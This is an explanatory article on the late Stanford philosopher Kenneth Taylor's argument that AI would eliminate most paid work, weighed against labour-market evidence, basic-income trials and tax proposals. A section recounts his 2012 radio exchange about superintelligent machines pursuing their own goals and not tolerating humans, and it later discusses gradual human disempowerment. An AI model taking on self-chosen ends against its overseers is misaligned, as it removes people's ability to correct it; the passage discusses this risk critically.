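# Kenneth Taylor on AI, Automation and the Loss of Jobs

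## Who was Kenneth Taylor, and why did he worry more about jobs than about superintelligent machines?

Kenneth Taylor (1954–2019) was an American philosopher of language and mind who taught at Stanford University and co-hosted the public radio programme Philosophy Talk. In his last years he argued that artificial intelligence would make most paid human work obsolete, possibly long before anyone built a machine with a mind like ours. He made this case in broadcasts, in posts on the programme's blog, and in "The Robots Are Coming", an essay for the magazine Boston Review.

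Four terms come up throughout the debate. Automation means having a machine or program do a task that a person used to do. Labour displacement happens when workers lose tasks or jobs to machines. Technological unemployment is lasting joblessness that occurs because machines replace workers faster than new work appears. A factory that automates its welding displaces its welders, but there is no technological unemployment if they soon find other jobs. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking.

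Taylor came from Sandusky, Ohio, and was a first-generation college student, according to Stanford News' *Stanford philosophy professor and co-host of Philosophy Talk Ken Taylor dies*. He joined Stanford in 1995, chaired its philosophy department from 2001 to 2009, and then spent nine years directing Symbolic Systems, a programme that combines computer science, psychology, linguistics and philosophy. He and his colleague John Perry started Philosophy Talk in 2005. He said on air that he spent a lot of time around people who built AI, though he was not an AI engineer or a labour economist himself. He died on 2 December 2019.

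### Where he made the argument

Taylor's views on AI and work are spread over several years:

- Philosophy Talk's *Turbo-Charging the Mind*, from December 2012. Taylor and Perry questioned Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a group concerned with the dangers of superintelligence.
- Philosophy Talk's *A World Without Work* (2017), with his co-host Debra Satz and the political philosopher Juliana Bidadanure.
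- A written answer to a listener just after that show, in Philosophy Talk's *Your Question*.
- Philosophy Talk's *Conscious Machines* (2019), with his co-host Josh Landy and the philosopher Susan Schneider. It aired six weeks before his death.
- The blog post that accompanied that show, Taylor's *Machine Consciousness* (2019).
- "The Robots Are Coming", which Boston Review apparently published in March 2020, after he died.

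The argument below rests on the broadcasts, the answer to the listener and the 2019 post. One passage probably comes from the essay. ArtsJournal's *Robots Will Change Everything* (2020), an item in a daily digest of arts news, quotes a Boston Review piece dated 10 March 2020, and both the date and the theme fit the essay. But the item doesn't give the piece's author or title, so the passage can support a reading of Taylor but isn't enough evidence for one by itself.

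The side Taylor takes at the start of a radio show is also weak evidence of what he believed, because each show opens with the hosts arguing opposite sides. In 2017 he opened as the optimist, telling Satz that she sounded like a Luddite and that new technology had always brought new jobs, while she warned that bots threatened the jobs of lawyers, engineers and doctors. At the start of the 2012 show, he defended the victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov as a real step towards intelligent machines. At the start of the 2019 show, he dismissed the same victory as hype and put it down to a software bug. He may have changed his mind in those seven years, but he was also arguing a different side in each show.

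His remarks after the guests arrive are better evidence. In 2017 he stopped mocking Luddites almost at once. He called the worst case "really, really bad" and pressed Bidadanure on what would become of people if demand for their labour collapsed. Later he noted that AI researchers had boasted since the 1950s that machines would eventually do anything a human can do, and do it better. "But actually, it is coming," he added.

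The blog posts have a related problem, because they merge both hosts' lines into one voice. Philosophy Talk's *Automation and the Future of Work* (2017) combines Satz's worries with Taylor's cheerfulness, so it cannot show what either of them thought. *Machine Consciousness* does the same under Taylor's byline. Its reassurance that robots will not take over "any time soon" echoes a line Landy spoke on air. The mixing matters less here, because Taylor put his name to the sentence and, when Landy suggested in the broadcast that it was far too soon to announce a robot revolution, replied, "Well, that's exactly right."

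### The argument for putting jobs first

In his 2019 post, Taylor complains that AI's cheerleaders have promised conscious, free and superior machines since the 1950s, and "we're still waiting". But he also calls the potential of AI "practically unlimited", and expects it to disrupt the world on a massive scale even if no machine ever becomes conscious.

He drew a distinction on air that reconciles the two. Some AI research tries to reverse-engineer the human mind, while other research tries to build "any possible intelligence you can", by whatever method works. The philosopher Chopra (2014) had already made the same distinction in *Don't Be a Crabby Patty About AI*, where cognitive science tries to replicate human thinking and engineering tries to build machines that perform tasks. An engineer in this sense succeeds when the machine does the job, and its inner workings hardly matter.

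An employer is in the same position as the engineer. A hospital that wants its scans read needs accurate readings, and has no commercial reason to care whether the program is conscious of reading them. Engineering alone can therefore displace workers, without answers to the hard questions about consciousness, selfhood and free will, which Taylor thought philosophers were nowhere near settling.

Taylor did not lay out his case step by step on the radio, but his remarks add up to something like this:

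1. To replace a worker, an employer needs a machine that does the worker's tasks better or more cheaply. It need not be conscious or generally intelligent.
2. Engineers can build such machines without understanding the human mind, and have begun to.
3. Owners will use the machines, because they pay. In the passage that ArtsJournal quotes, owners would drop human workers "as unhesitatingly as they have always set aside outmoded technology".
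4. Retraining gives workers no lasting escape, since another program will be waiting at each higher level of skill.
5. A machine with a mind and purposes of its own would require an understanding of minds that nobody has yet.
6. Therefore AI will do away with most human work well before machines could take over, and the loss of work deserves serious attention now.

The claim that specialised machines are enough met the most resistance. When a listener emailed about unemployment during the 2019 show, Taylor said that demand for human labour would at some point fall "practically to zero" if society handled AI badly. Schneider was also very worried about technological unemployment, but she thought that joblessness on that scale would require a flexible intelligence able to connect ideas across subjects, as professors and therapists must.

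Taylor answered that a machine could reduce the number of professors without matching one. If recorded lectures by the best teacher in the world were available everywhere, most other teachers would lose part of their market. He called this a "pincer effect", in which many technologies converge on the same job and each takes over part of it. Schneider accepted the point once he had widened it from AI to the internet and data technologies in general.

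It is a good answer, but it proves less than Taylor wanted. A recorded lecture can replace a live one, but someone still has to mark the work, supervise students and talk with them in the corridor. To end "most human labor", as he put it, machines would have to take over nearly all the remaining tasks, or customers would have to be persuaded to do without them. Those tasks may require flexible intelligence in Schneider's sense, and if so, mass unemployment and very general AI would arrive closer together than Taylor assumed.

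### He did not think superintelligence was safe

Taylor's 2012 conversation with Salamon shows that he did not find talk of dangerous machines silly, though the 2019 post alone could give that impression.

Salamon defined intelligence as the power to reach goals across many different domains. She saw danger in a machine that had this power and the wrong goals, even if it was neither conscious nor malicious. She thought that designing a superintelligence with human goals was a much harder technical problem than designing one with arbitrary goals.

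Taylor replied that people should never build a machine that can set its own ends, a rule he described as "sort of a Kantian law". The machine could reason brilliantly about means, such as how to avoid falling off a cliff, but it should never decide what is worth wanting. Salamon objected that no clear technical line separates a tool from a thing with its own ends. She said that evolution "designed" people to spread their genes and gave them a taste for sweet food and other pleasures for that purpose, but people then invented artificial flavourings and birth control.

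She also replied that a machine with humane goals would want to keep them, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, because he does not want people to die. Taylor was not persuaded. He thought nobody could guarantee the goals in the first place, and he could not see "a non-dystopian future for beings smarter than us" that chose their own goals. He asked, "Why would they put up with us?"

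Salamon gave humanity a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, a number she said was made up, though with some thought behind it. Taylor suspected that the true figure was lower. He thought success required both that people could solve the problem at all and that politics, economies and human wisdom would mature in time to manage the result. He considered the first plausible and the second very unlikely, so the chance of both was small. He offered no figures, but if the chances were 80% and 20%, for example, the chance of both would be 16%. He cited nuclear technology as a precedent because it arrived during a war and was first used as a weapon. Salamon answered that nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone, which gives all sides a reason to cooperate. Taylor replied that people act on whether they *believe* they will profit, and their beliefs are often false.

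Taylor put job loss first because he expected it to happen sooner. Nothing he said on air implies that it would do more harm than superintelligent machines. He was still worried about those machines in 2019, when he told Schneider that people who try to build humanlike tools without whatever makes humans resist being used might find that the machines go on to develop by themselves.

The 2012 rule also has a consequence that Taylor does not seem to have drawn. The machine he called "non-threatening", which reasons superbly about means but has no ends of its own, is also the ideal replacement for an employee. He made a similar point in 2019, when he remarked that people have always wanted tools as capable as a slave, and that AI might supply the capability without the will to revolt. His proposed safeguard against superintelligence would therefore not protect jobs, because a company could follow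 it fully and still replace its entire staff.

### Does it make sense to rank by what comes first?

The nearness of job losses only partly justifies Taylor's greater worry about them. A near danger leaves less time to prepare, which is a reason to start on it early, but that doesn't make it a worse danger. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance of superintelligence arriving within the next few decades. If the chance of then avoiding disaster is below 40%, as he suspected, the chance of disaster after it arrives is above 60%, and the overall risk is more than 3%. A 3% chance of losing everyone is not obviously a smaller worry than a near-certainty of mass unemployment, terrible as that would be. Someone who accepted those numbers could reasonably want a great deal of work on both.

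Taylor's ranking would have more force if talk of extinction made people worry less about harms such as unemployment. Critics of existential-risk talk often say that it distracts from immediate harms in this way. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, tested this in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, stressed its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, then asked how concerned they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about immediate harms, which remained the larger worry throughout.

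That is good evidence against a simple trade-off in the public mind. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time in a session, and about foundations with fixed budgets, where money for one problem can come out of another. But Taylor's complaint in 2019 was about hype, and it did not depend on the claim about distraction.

### What has happened to his timetable

Taylor ranked the two worries by which problem would come first, so his ranking depends on how fast he expected AI to advance. In 2019 he thought the field was "nowhere near" tapping its potential. He reasoned that nobody knew how the brain produces consciousness, creativity or compassion, so he saw little reason to expect anyone to program them soon.

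METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, tracks progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on such tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It also reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

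A model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to catch its failures, and software is unusually easy to check, so these numbers do not show that a model can hold down a job. Still, AI developers got this far without an account of how the brain produces consciousness, as we would expect from Taylor's distinction between copying the mind and building any intelligence that works. However, that distinction applies to superintelligence too. If a machine can do an accountant's work without a humanlike mind, it is hard to see why a machine would need one to outthink all accountants combined. Salamon had said in 2012 that the power to reshape the world does not require consciousness, and Schneider told Taylor in 2019 that the greatest intelligences on the planet might one day be AIs with no experience at all.

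So our ignorance about the brain was never a good reason to expect a long gap between the loss of jobs and the arrival of superintelligence. There may still be a gap, but it looks much shorter than it did in 2019, and that weakens the case for worrying about the two dangers one at a time.

### Where the two worries meet

The loss of work could also threaten humanity's future without any machine seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so both have to offer something in return. As AI takes over these roles, firms and states depend less on people and have less reason to keep them content.

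This can happen without anyone intending it. A firm replaces staff because its competitors have done so, and a ministry does the same because the software is cheaper. Losses in one area spread to others, since whoever gains economically can buy political influence and use it to shape the rules. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually and permanently lose the ability to change course, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

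It is hard to say how likely this is. Pensioners and shareholders already live on other people's work, and they have plenty of political weight. Voters who saw the process coming could act while their votes still counted, perhaps with help from AI systems that did what people asked. But pensioners live in states that still depend on working people, and the argument is about what happens when states depend on almost nobody's work.

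Taylor had a similar thought in 2017. He worried on air about "micro decisions", each sensible for the company that makes it, which add up to a result that nobody has checked against the human good. A week later he told his listener that if the robots took our jobs, "we'd better make darned sure they don't take our government too." He was fairly hopeful about that, because people without jobs would have more time for politics. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. Governments and employers have listened to ordinary people largely because they needed them, and people who have lost their jobs cannot go on strike.

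## Which jobs did he expect machines to take, and what has happened since?

Taylor expected AI to take over most paid work, both skilled and unskilled. The broadest version of this claim is in a Boston Review passage, quoted by ArtsJournal, that is probably his. Its author predicts that AI-driven devices will soon do, at lower cost, almost any work for which employers would pay a person "a decent wage", and that owners will then feel "ever increasing pressure" to replace their workers.

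The passage lists no occupations, so the details here come from his broadcasts. In the 2017 Philosophy Talk episode, he mentioned reading something that ranked the top 100 jobs. He said machines would eliminate or drastically reduce 33 of them within ten years, and that those 33 employed 45% of all workers. He didn't name the source, but it may have been *Humans Need Not Apply*, a popular 2014 video by the YouTuber CGP Grey, which also goes down a list of the largest American occupations to number 33 and arrives at 45% of the workforce.

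Satz, his co-host, gave the most specific warnings in that show. Besides the professions, she named six million drivers and cashiers, who she said were losing "good middle class jobs". One listener checked her claim about cashiers and commented on the Philosophy Talk website that a typical cashier earned about $21,500 a year. A couple who both worked as cashiers and had two children would therefore together earn less than $46,960, the minimum then for a middle-class family of four.

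Taylor himself gave few examples of work he expected machines to take over. He mentioned tax returns and bank tellers in 2017, and professors in 2019. When arguing the optimist's side, he gave software engineers as an example of the new jobs that technology creates.

Competition pushes businesses to automate. Bidadanure, the guest in 2017, described sushi restaurants in Japan that replace staff with machines and undercut their rivals, who must then do the same or close. Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, argues more generally that if a producer does not reduce its costs, its competitors will reduce theirs and drive it out of business. An owner who would rather keep the staff faces the same pressure.

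Taylor asked on air how an economy could run with 40% or 50% unemployment, since nobody can get rich without customers. But a single firm can still gain by automating, because most of the lost sales fall on other businesses. A restaurant that dismisses its waiters saves all their wages and loses only the few meals they would have bought there. If every firm does the same, all of them could end up worse off.

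### How automated tasks turn into lost jobs

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, only some of which machines may be able to do. Bidadanure used this task-based view when she cited a study in which machines could take over at least 30% of the activities in most American occupations.

Suppose ten clerks process insurance claims, and software takes over 40% of their hours. If the number of claims stays the same, six clerks can do the remaining work. If lower prices bring in half as many claims again, the firm needs nine. To keep all ten, claims would have to rise by two-thirds. In general:

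clerks needed = original clerks × growth in demand × (1 − automated share)

Growth in demand is given here as a multiple, so a 50% rise counts as 1.5. If 90% of the work is automated, demand would have to grow tenfold to save every job. If all of it is automated, the firm needs no clerks, however many claims come in.

Much of the disagreement about automation is over which part of this formula matters. Optimists emphasise demand. Fake Nous' *In Praise of Job Destruction*, an essay on a philosophy blog, argues that higher productivity leads to unemployment only if total production is fixed, and that the same number of workers can produce more instead. Workers can also change trades. Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* (2018) gives the example of stable boys who became car mechanics, and describes two centuries of failed predictions going back to the Luddites.

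American banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines between 1980 and 2010, yet the number of tellers rose slightly, from about 500,000 to 550,000. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more of their time selling services. The number of tellers fell later, when customers began banking on their phones and needed tellers for fewer tasks.

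So the share of work that is automated can rise harmlessly for decades and then start to cause harm. The historical record mostly covers machines that left people plenty to do, and it is weaker evidence about the machines Taylor predicted, which would do nearly everything.

The formula is also a reason to be careful with figures for exposure, the share of a job's tasks that current AI could do or speed up. A clerk's job with 40% exposure does not have a 40% chance of disappearing, because the software may only make the clerk faster at some of those tasks, the firm may not buy it, or demand may grow.

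### If machines could do every task

People might keep some work even if machines were better at all of it. The usual argument for this is comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of computing can either earn $100 by designing drugs or do an hour of a clerk's work. Using it for the clerk's work means giving up $100, so it makes sense to pay a clerk $30 instead. For the same reason, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs a secretary.

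The argument works while computing is scarce. If companies build so much of it that a machine can do an hour of a clerk's work for $3, no employer has much reason to pay the clerk more than about $3 an hour. There might still be work for the clerk, as the theory predicts, but nobody in a rich country could live on that wage. In the United States, the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour would make such a job illegal in most cases, so the clerk would probably be unemployed.

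The words "decent wage" make the claim compatible with comparative advantage, because people could keep plenty of work and still not earn a decent living from it. They also make the claim somewhat hard to disprove, since a defender could dismiss any surviving job as badly paid. A fair test would take the jobs that pay decently now and check whether people still do them later for similar pay.

Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages could collapse, even though average wages have risen through two centuries of automation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any task a person can.) His argument is only about wages, so people with other income might still live well.

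The labour economist David Autor has long been one of the best-known optimists. Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, argued that AI could extend expertise to more workers and so make people without elite training more valuable. But Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, consider two broad scenarios. In one, new kinds of expertise appear that we don't foresee today, and the hard part is the transition. In the other, human expertise loses its economic value as machines become cheaper and more capable. The second is very close to what Taylor feared, and even Autor now treats it as a case to plan for.

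Bidadanure raised a different limit, that we might want to keep teaching and caring for people ourselves even if machines could do it better. Customers who feel this way would pay extra for a human, however cheap computing became. This preference could protect many teachers and nurses, but it would do little for people who process claims, because hardly anyone minds who handles the paperwork.

### 47% or 9%?

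The most famous forecast of Taylor's time came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University in 2013. With help from machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and applied it to 702 occupations. They estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations with a high risk of automation (above 70%). The journalist Andrés Oppenheimer, whose book has the same title as Taylor's essay, gave the time frame as fifteen to twenty years in a passage quoted in RealClearBooks' *Are Robots Competing for Your Job?* (2019).

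Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used the same threshold in 2016 and got an average of 9% across 21 mostly rich countries. The difference comes mainly from how they measured tasks. Frey and Osborne gave each occupation a single score, as if everyone in it did the same things, while Arntz and her colleagues used a survey in which workers described their own tasks. For example, Frey and Osborne had put the risk for bookkeeping clerks at 98%, but only about a quarter of those clerks worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact.

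The lower figure was more accurate over the following decade. But it relied on the assumption that dealing with people protects a job, which is less convincing now that chatbots handle customer complaints. An older assumption has also become less convincing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* recounts that an influential 2003 paper by Autor and others held that machines could perform "routine" tasks, which rely on explicit knowledge. Nobody can write down full rules for drafting a good advertisement, but AI models learn from examples instead.

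Both studies estimated what machines could technically do, not how many people would be unemployed. Taylor's figure was bolder because it had a date. His ten years end in September 2027, and the United States had about 150 million workers when he spoke, so 45% would be nearly 70 million. Even if "drastic reduction" meant that only half of those jobs went, more than 30 million would be lost. The forecast that Taylor repeated will almost certainly fail. Cameron reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (2026) that economists at Goldman Sachs still describe the American job market as a "low-hire, low-fire form of full employment" and expect it to stay that way through 2027.

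### Fewer people hired

There are real effects, though, mostly in hiring. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied monthly payroll records for millions of American workers. They compared people of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm. From late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to the least exposed. Among software developers of that age it fell by about 20%, while older workers in comparable jobs made gains, according to JBizNews' *New Grads Face The Tightest Entry-Level Labor Market In Years*.

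The comparison within firms accounts for the simplest alternative explanation, since a company that freezes all hiring when interest rates rise would cut its exposed and unexposed jobs alike. It doesn't account for the possibility that companies hired far too many developers in 2021 and then stopped, although the researchers found the same pattern after they left out technology firms. The gap has grown. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites a Stanford study from August 2026 that put young workers' employment in highly exposed occupations about 19% below where it would otherwise be.

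Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had not changed earnings or hours in Denmark in any of 11 exposed occupations, which included accountants, teachers and software developers. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who used chatbots with those who did not, and workplaces that encouraged their use with those that did not. Users saved about 3% of their working time, which in the clerks' office would equal three-tenths of one job.

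The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Danish survey mostly measured effects on people who already had jobs, while the American losses fell on people trying to get their first one. The Danish data also end in 2024, before AI models could complete even the hour-long software tasks that METR recorded in March 2025. The survey is therefore good evidence that early chatbots changed little for people in work, but weak evidence about the effects of AI in 2026.

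A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US also suggests that employers are hiring fewer white-collar workers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes how the researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend in American white-collar employment and compared it with the actual number. There were about 31.9 million jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million or so expected from the trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

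The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also explain the gap from the trend. Their figures on job adverts are a little more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the broader economy it hardly moved. That is a modest fall, and the industries that use AI most also over-hired in the pandemic. AI probably explains part of the 1.5 million, but nobody has shown how much.

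### Fewer layoffs than he expected

Goldman's economists have counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, explains that the count includes only announced cuts, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It could also be too high, because a company may prefer telling investors that it is adopting AI to telling them that its sales are poor. As of June, Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries.

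Layoffs attributed to AI fell by 97% between May and October 2026, even though AI became more capable over those months. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers cited AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May, about 40% of that month's total, and for 1,265 in October. A few large employers can swing a monthly count, so the drop doesn't show that the danger has passed.

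Some of the cuts may not fit Taylor's mechanism. Andy Challenger of the same firm said in April that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". Companies will spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2026, and some may be dismissing people to help pay for it. Those workers would have lost their jobs because of AI even though no machine can do their work. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, doubts that automation explains the layoffs and cites an analysis in which workers who use AI put in 90 more minutes a day than those who don't. But that may be because busy people are more likely to use AI.

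Taylor was right about the owners' incentive but too confident about how quickly they would act. In the Boston Review passage, they drop workers as readily as old machines. Most employers have instead kept their staff and hired fewer new people, so applicants have been affected more than employees. Dismissing people costs money and damages morale, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, mentions sceptics who think bosses keep people around for reasons that have little to do with output. A company can also save wages quietly by not replacing those who leave.

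That could change in a recession. Lichtenberg reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, layoffs could rise suddenly after a long calm, and the low layoffs of 2026 would be poor evidence of the eventual total. Goldman's forecast of one in 11 workers, or about 9%, is far less than the fall in demand for labour "practically to zero" that Taylor feared in 2019, but it would still mean well over ten million American workers.

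Those who do lose their jobs may find it hard to recover. Young people have suffered most from the fall in hiring, but Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) that among displaced workers, those aged 35 and over are hit hardest, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer.

### Office work was hit first

So far AI has mainly affected people who work at screens. Goldman's economists see it holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, and Goldman added finance, telecoms and administrative services in an October memo. Manual workers have done better. The unemployment gap between Americans with and without degrees has narrowed, and Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, cites a Burning Glass analysis suggesting that workers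 without degrees may have their best job market in years. AI has also created manual work. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022, though these jobs end when the buildings are finished.

Taylor foresaw part of this. He told Bidadanure that technology threatened more than "the poor and the precarious", and he never assumed that education would protect people's jobs. In 2019 he said that several technologies could put pressure on professors' jobs at once, which describes office work in 2026 better than factory work. But he didn't predict that office jobs would be affected first. Bidadanure didn't either. Her study picked out manufacturing, packing, construction, maintenance and farming as the places where machines could cheaply take over up to a quarter of tasks by 2025. Taylor had used software engineering as his example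 of a job that technology created, and it became one of the first that AI made harder to enter.

Manual and service workers may not be spared for long. In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations (the range is 6 million to 16 million) may need to change occupation over the next decade. They think the economy could still create more jobs than automation replaces, but that only one in seven of those workers could move with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly office support, retail and transport. Retail and transport include the cashiers and drivers Satz worried about in 2017.

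## Who did he think would gain and lose, and what could society do about it?

Taylor expected the owners of the machines to gain and most people who live by selling their labour to lose. In his 2017 answer to a Philosophy Talk listener, he wrote that falling demand for human work might make some people "very very rich and other people very very poor". He thought charity was very unlikely to be enough, though he pointed out that some rich people give a lot away and didn't think all wealth was ill-gotten.

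He returned to the subject in a March 2019 lecture at Bradley University in Illinois. Bradley University's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) announced it under the same main title as his Boston Review essay. According to Bradley University's *The Robots Are Coming* (2019), he complained that owners had "foisted" disruptive technology on society. He said he liked the market, "but it's not God," and that decisions about such technology could not be left to those who stood to profit.

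Economists call the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital the labour share. In American business it stayed above 60% for most of the late twentieth century. It had fallen to 53.8% by the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest figure since official records began in 1947. Most of that fall came before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused much of it.

A fall in wages' share of income doesn't always make workers poorer. If the share fell from 54% to 20%, total wages would stay the same as long as the economy grew 2.7-fold. But few households could live on dividends if their wages disappeared. The richest tenth of American households own nearly 90% of the stock held by households, and the poorer half own about 1%.

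### Would the rich have to share?

Taylor told the listener not to worry about the rich "hoarding absolutely everything for themselves" because, as he had said on air, nobody gets rich without customers. He thought the rich could get away with hoarding when 4% of people were unemployed, but that at 45% everyone would get poorer together, so the rich would share out of self-preservation.

Bidadanure had made a similar point on the 2017 Philosophy Talk episode. She said that even the free-market economist Milton Friedman had wanted the state to top up the lowest incomes so that the poorest could consume again. She also thought the rich had reason to fear the unrest that mass insecurity would bring.

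The argument about customers is weaker than Taylor thought, because owners can buy from one another. Suppose machines do all the work in a country and a thousand families own them. The families could stop making bread for the public and have the machines make yachts, private hospitals and more machines. Total production might not fall, since their spending would replace everyone else's. And even if the owners would all be better off with more customers, each would prefer the others to pay for it.

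Taylor's second argument doesn't depend on the owners' goodwill. He told the listener that nobody pays taxes out of kindness, so governments force people to pay. On air he was less sure that governments would manage it. He expected capitalists to break up unions, try to take control of the state, and escape regulation by operating across borders. He thought that if the public really controlled automation, it would either stop work from disappearing or demand "massive redistribution". Much therefore depends on whether people keep their political power, which Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose along with their jobs.

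### Basic income

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement or means test. Taylor called it "possibly a very viable solution" for a future with little demand for labour.

Bidadanure, who ran Stanford's Basic Income Lab, called a universal basic income "the least we can do". She argued that many poor people never receive the means-tested benefits they are entitled to, and that a payment to everyone would carry less stigma. It would also let people refuse a demeaning job or leave an abusive relationship. The rich would receive it too, but would pay for most of it through their taxes.

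Satz thought that too small a payment wouldn't let anyone afford to leave a bad job, but a large one would be expensive and might lead people to stop working. Bidadanure mentioned a planned trial of $2,000 a month. Paying that to every American adult would cost over $6 trillion a year, more than the federal government collects in taxes. Better-off people would return much of the money through taxes, but tax rates would still have to rise steeply.

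The trial she mentioned was a project in Oakland run by the start-up incubator Y Combinator. It grew into the OpenResearch study, which took place in Texas and Illinois and paid half as much. From late 2020, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month.

Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payments reduced recipients' other income by about $1,500 a year and their work by about 1.3 hours a week. The share of recipients in the labour force fell by 2 percentage points. In a later version of the paper, the estimates were about $2,000 and 3.9 points. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and their jobs did not get better. In a companion study, stress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but the improvement faded after that.

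So most people kept working, and even on the higher estimate they gave up only about a sixth of what they received. The lack of better jobs counts against Bidadanure's hope that a basic income would give workers more bargaining power, but it isn't a fair test, because an employer has no reason to improve a job when only one applicant in several thousand can afford to turn it down.

A trial like this also can't show how a whole economy without jobs would behave. The money came from outside, so nobody's taxes rose to pay for it. Too few people received it to change rents, prices or wages, and they all knew it would stop after three years. Most importantly, the recipients lived near plenty of employers, so the study measured how much people choose to work when they can find a job. Taylor was worried about people who can't find one.

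Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, often between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time. But the dividend is too small to live on, and the money comes from oil rather than taxes on wages.

The usual objection to a basic income, that it makes people work less, would be much weaker in the world Taylor feared. If machines can do nearly everything, society loses little when someone doesn't work. Governments would find it harder to decide whom to tax, because they now raise so much of their money from wages.

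### Taxing the machines or owning them

Bidadanure suggested taxing robots and wealth as an easy way to pay for a basic income. It's probably harder than that, because a robot tax would need a definition of a robot. A definition that covered mechanical arms but not software would miss most of the machines that now threaten office work.

Recent work takes the problem of lost wages more seriously. Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, models an economy in which machines can do all the work that growth requires. As computing power grows in this model, workers' share of income falls towards zero, even if they still earn wages. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that governments could at first replace taxes on wages with taxes on what people consume. If AI systems later used up a growing share of output, human consumption would become too small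 a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems.

That second stage is also a reply to Taylor's claim that robots would never replace human consumption. An economy can devote more and more of its output to chips, power stations and data centres, even though machines don't take holidays or wear shoes.

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (2025) go further in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, arguing that if machines can fully replace workers, wealth will keep concentrating because the rich save more of their income and tend to earn higher returns. They propose steeply progressive taxes on capital, which countries would need to coordinate.

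The best objection to such taxes is that they discourage people from building the machines that would make everyone richer. A country that acted alone might also drive investment abroad, as Taylor suggested when he said that capital "goes transnational". Owners can't easily move a finished data centre, but they can build the next one elsewhere.

Satz preferred to ask who owns the robots. If the public owned them, she said, people could choose when and where to use them. An obvious danger is that the state would then hold even more economic power than large companies do now. Philosophy Talk's *Radical Ideas about Markets*, a 2018 post that mixes arguments for and against markets, says many people would choose decentralised markets over a command economy "any day". But it also blames the market for letting automation ruin whole communities, and treats unions as a useful check on corporate power.

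Governments could instead buy shares in private companies and pay the dividends to citizens, which would spread the profits without putting officials in charge of the companies. However, the managers of a fund that depends on dividends would have a reason to favour whatever raises profits, including replacing staff. The public would get little of the control that Satz wanted.

The United States has already taken a small step towards sharing capital. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the money grew by 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18. That might cover a month or two of living costs, so a fund that could replace wages would have to be hundreds of times larger.

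### His father's job

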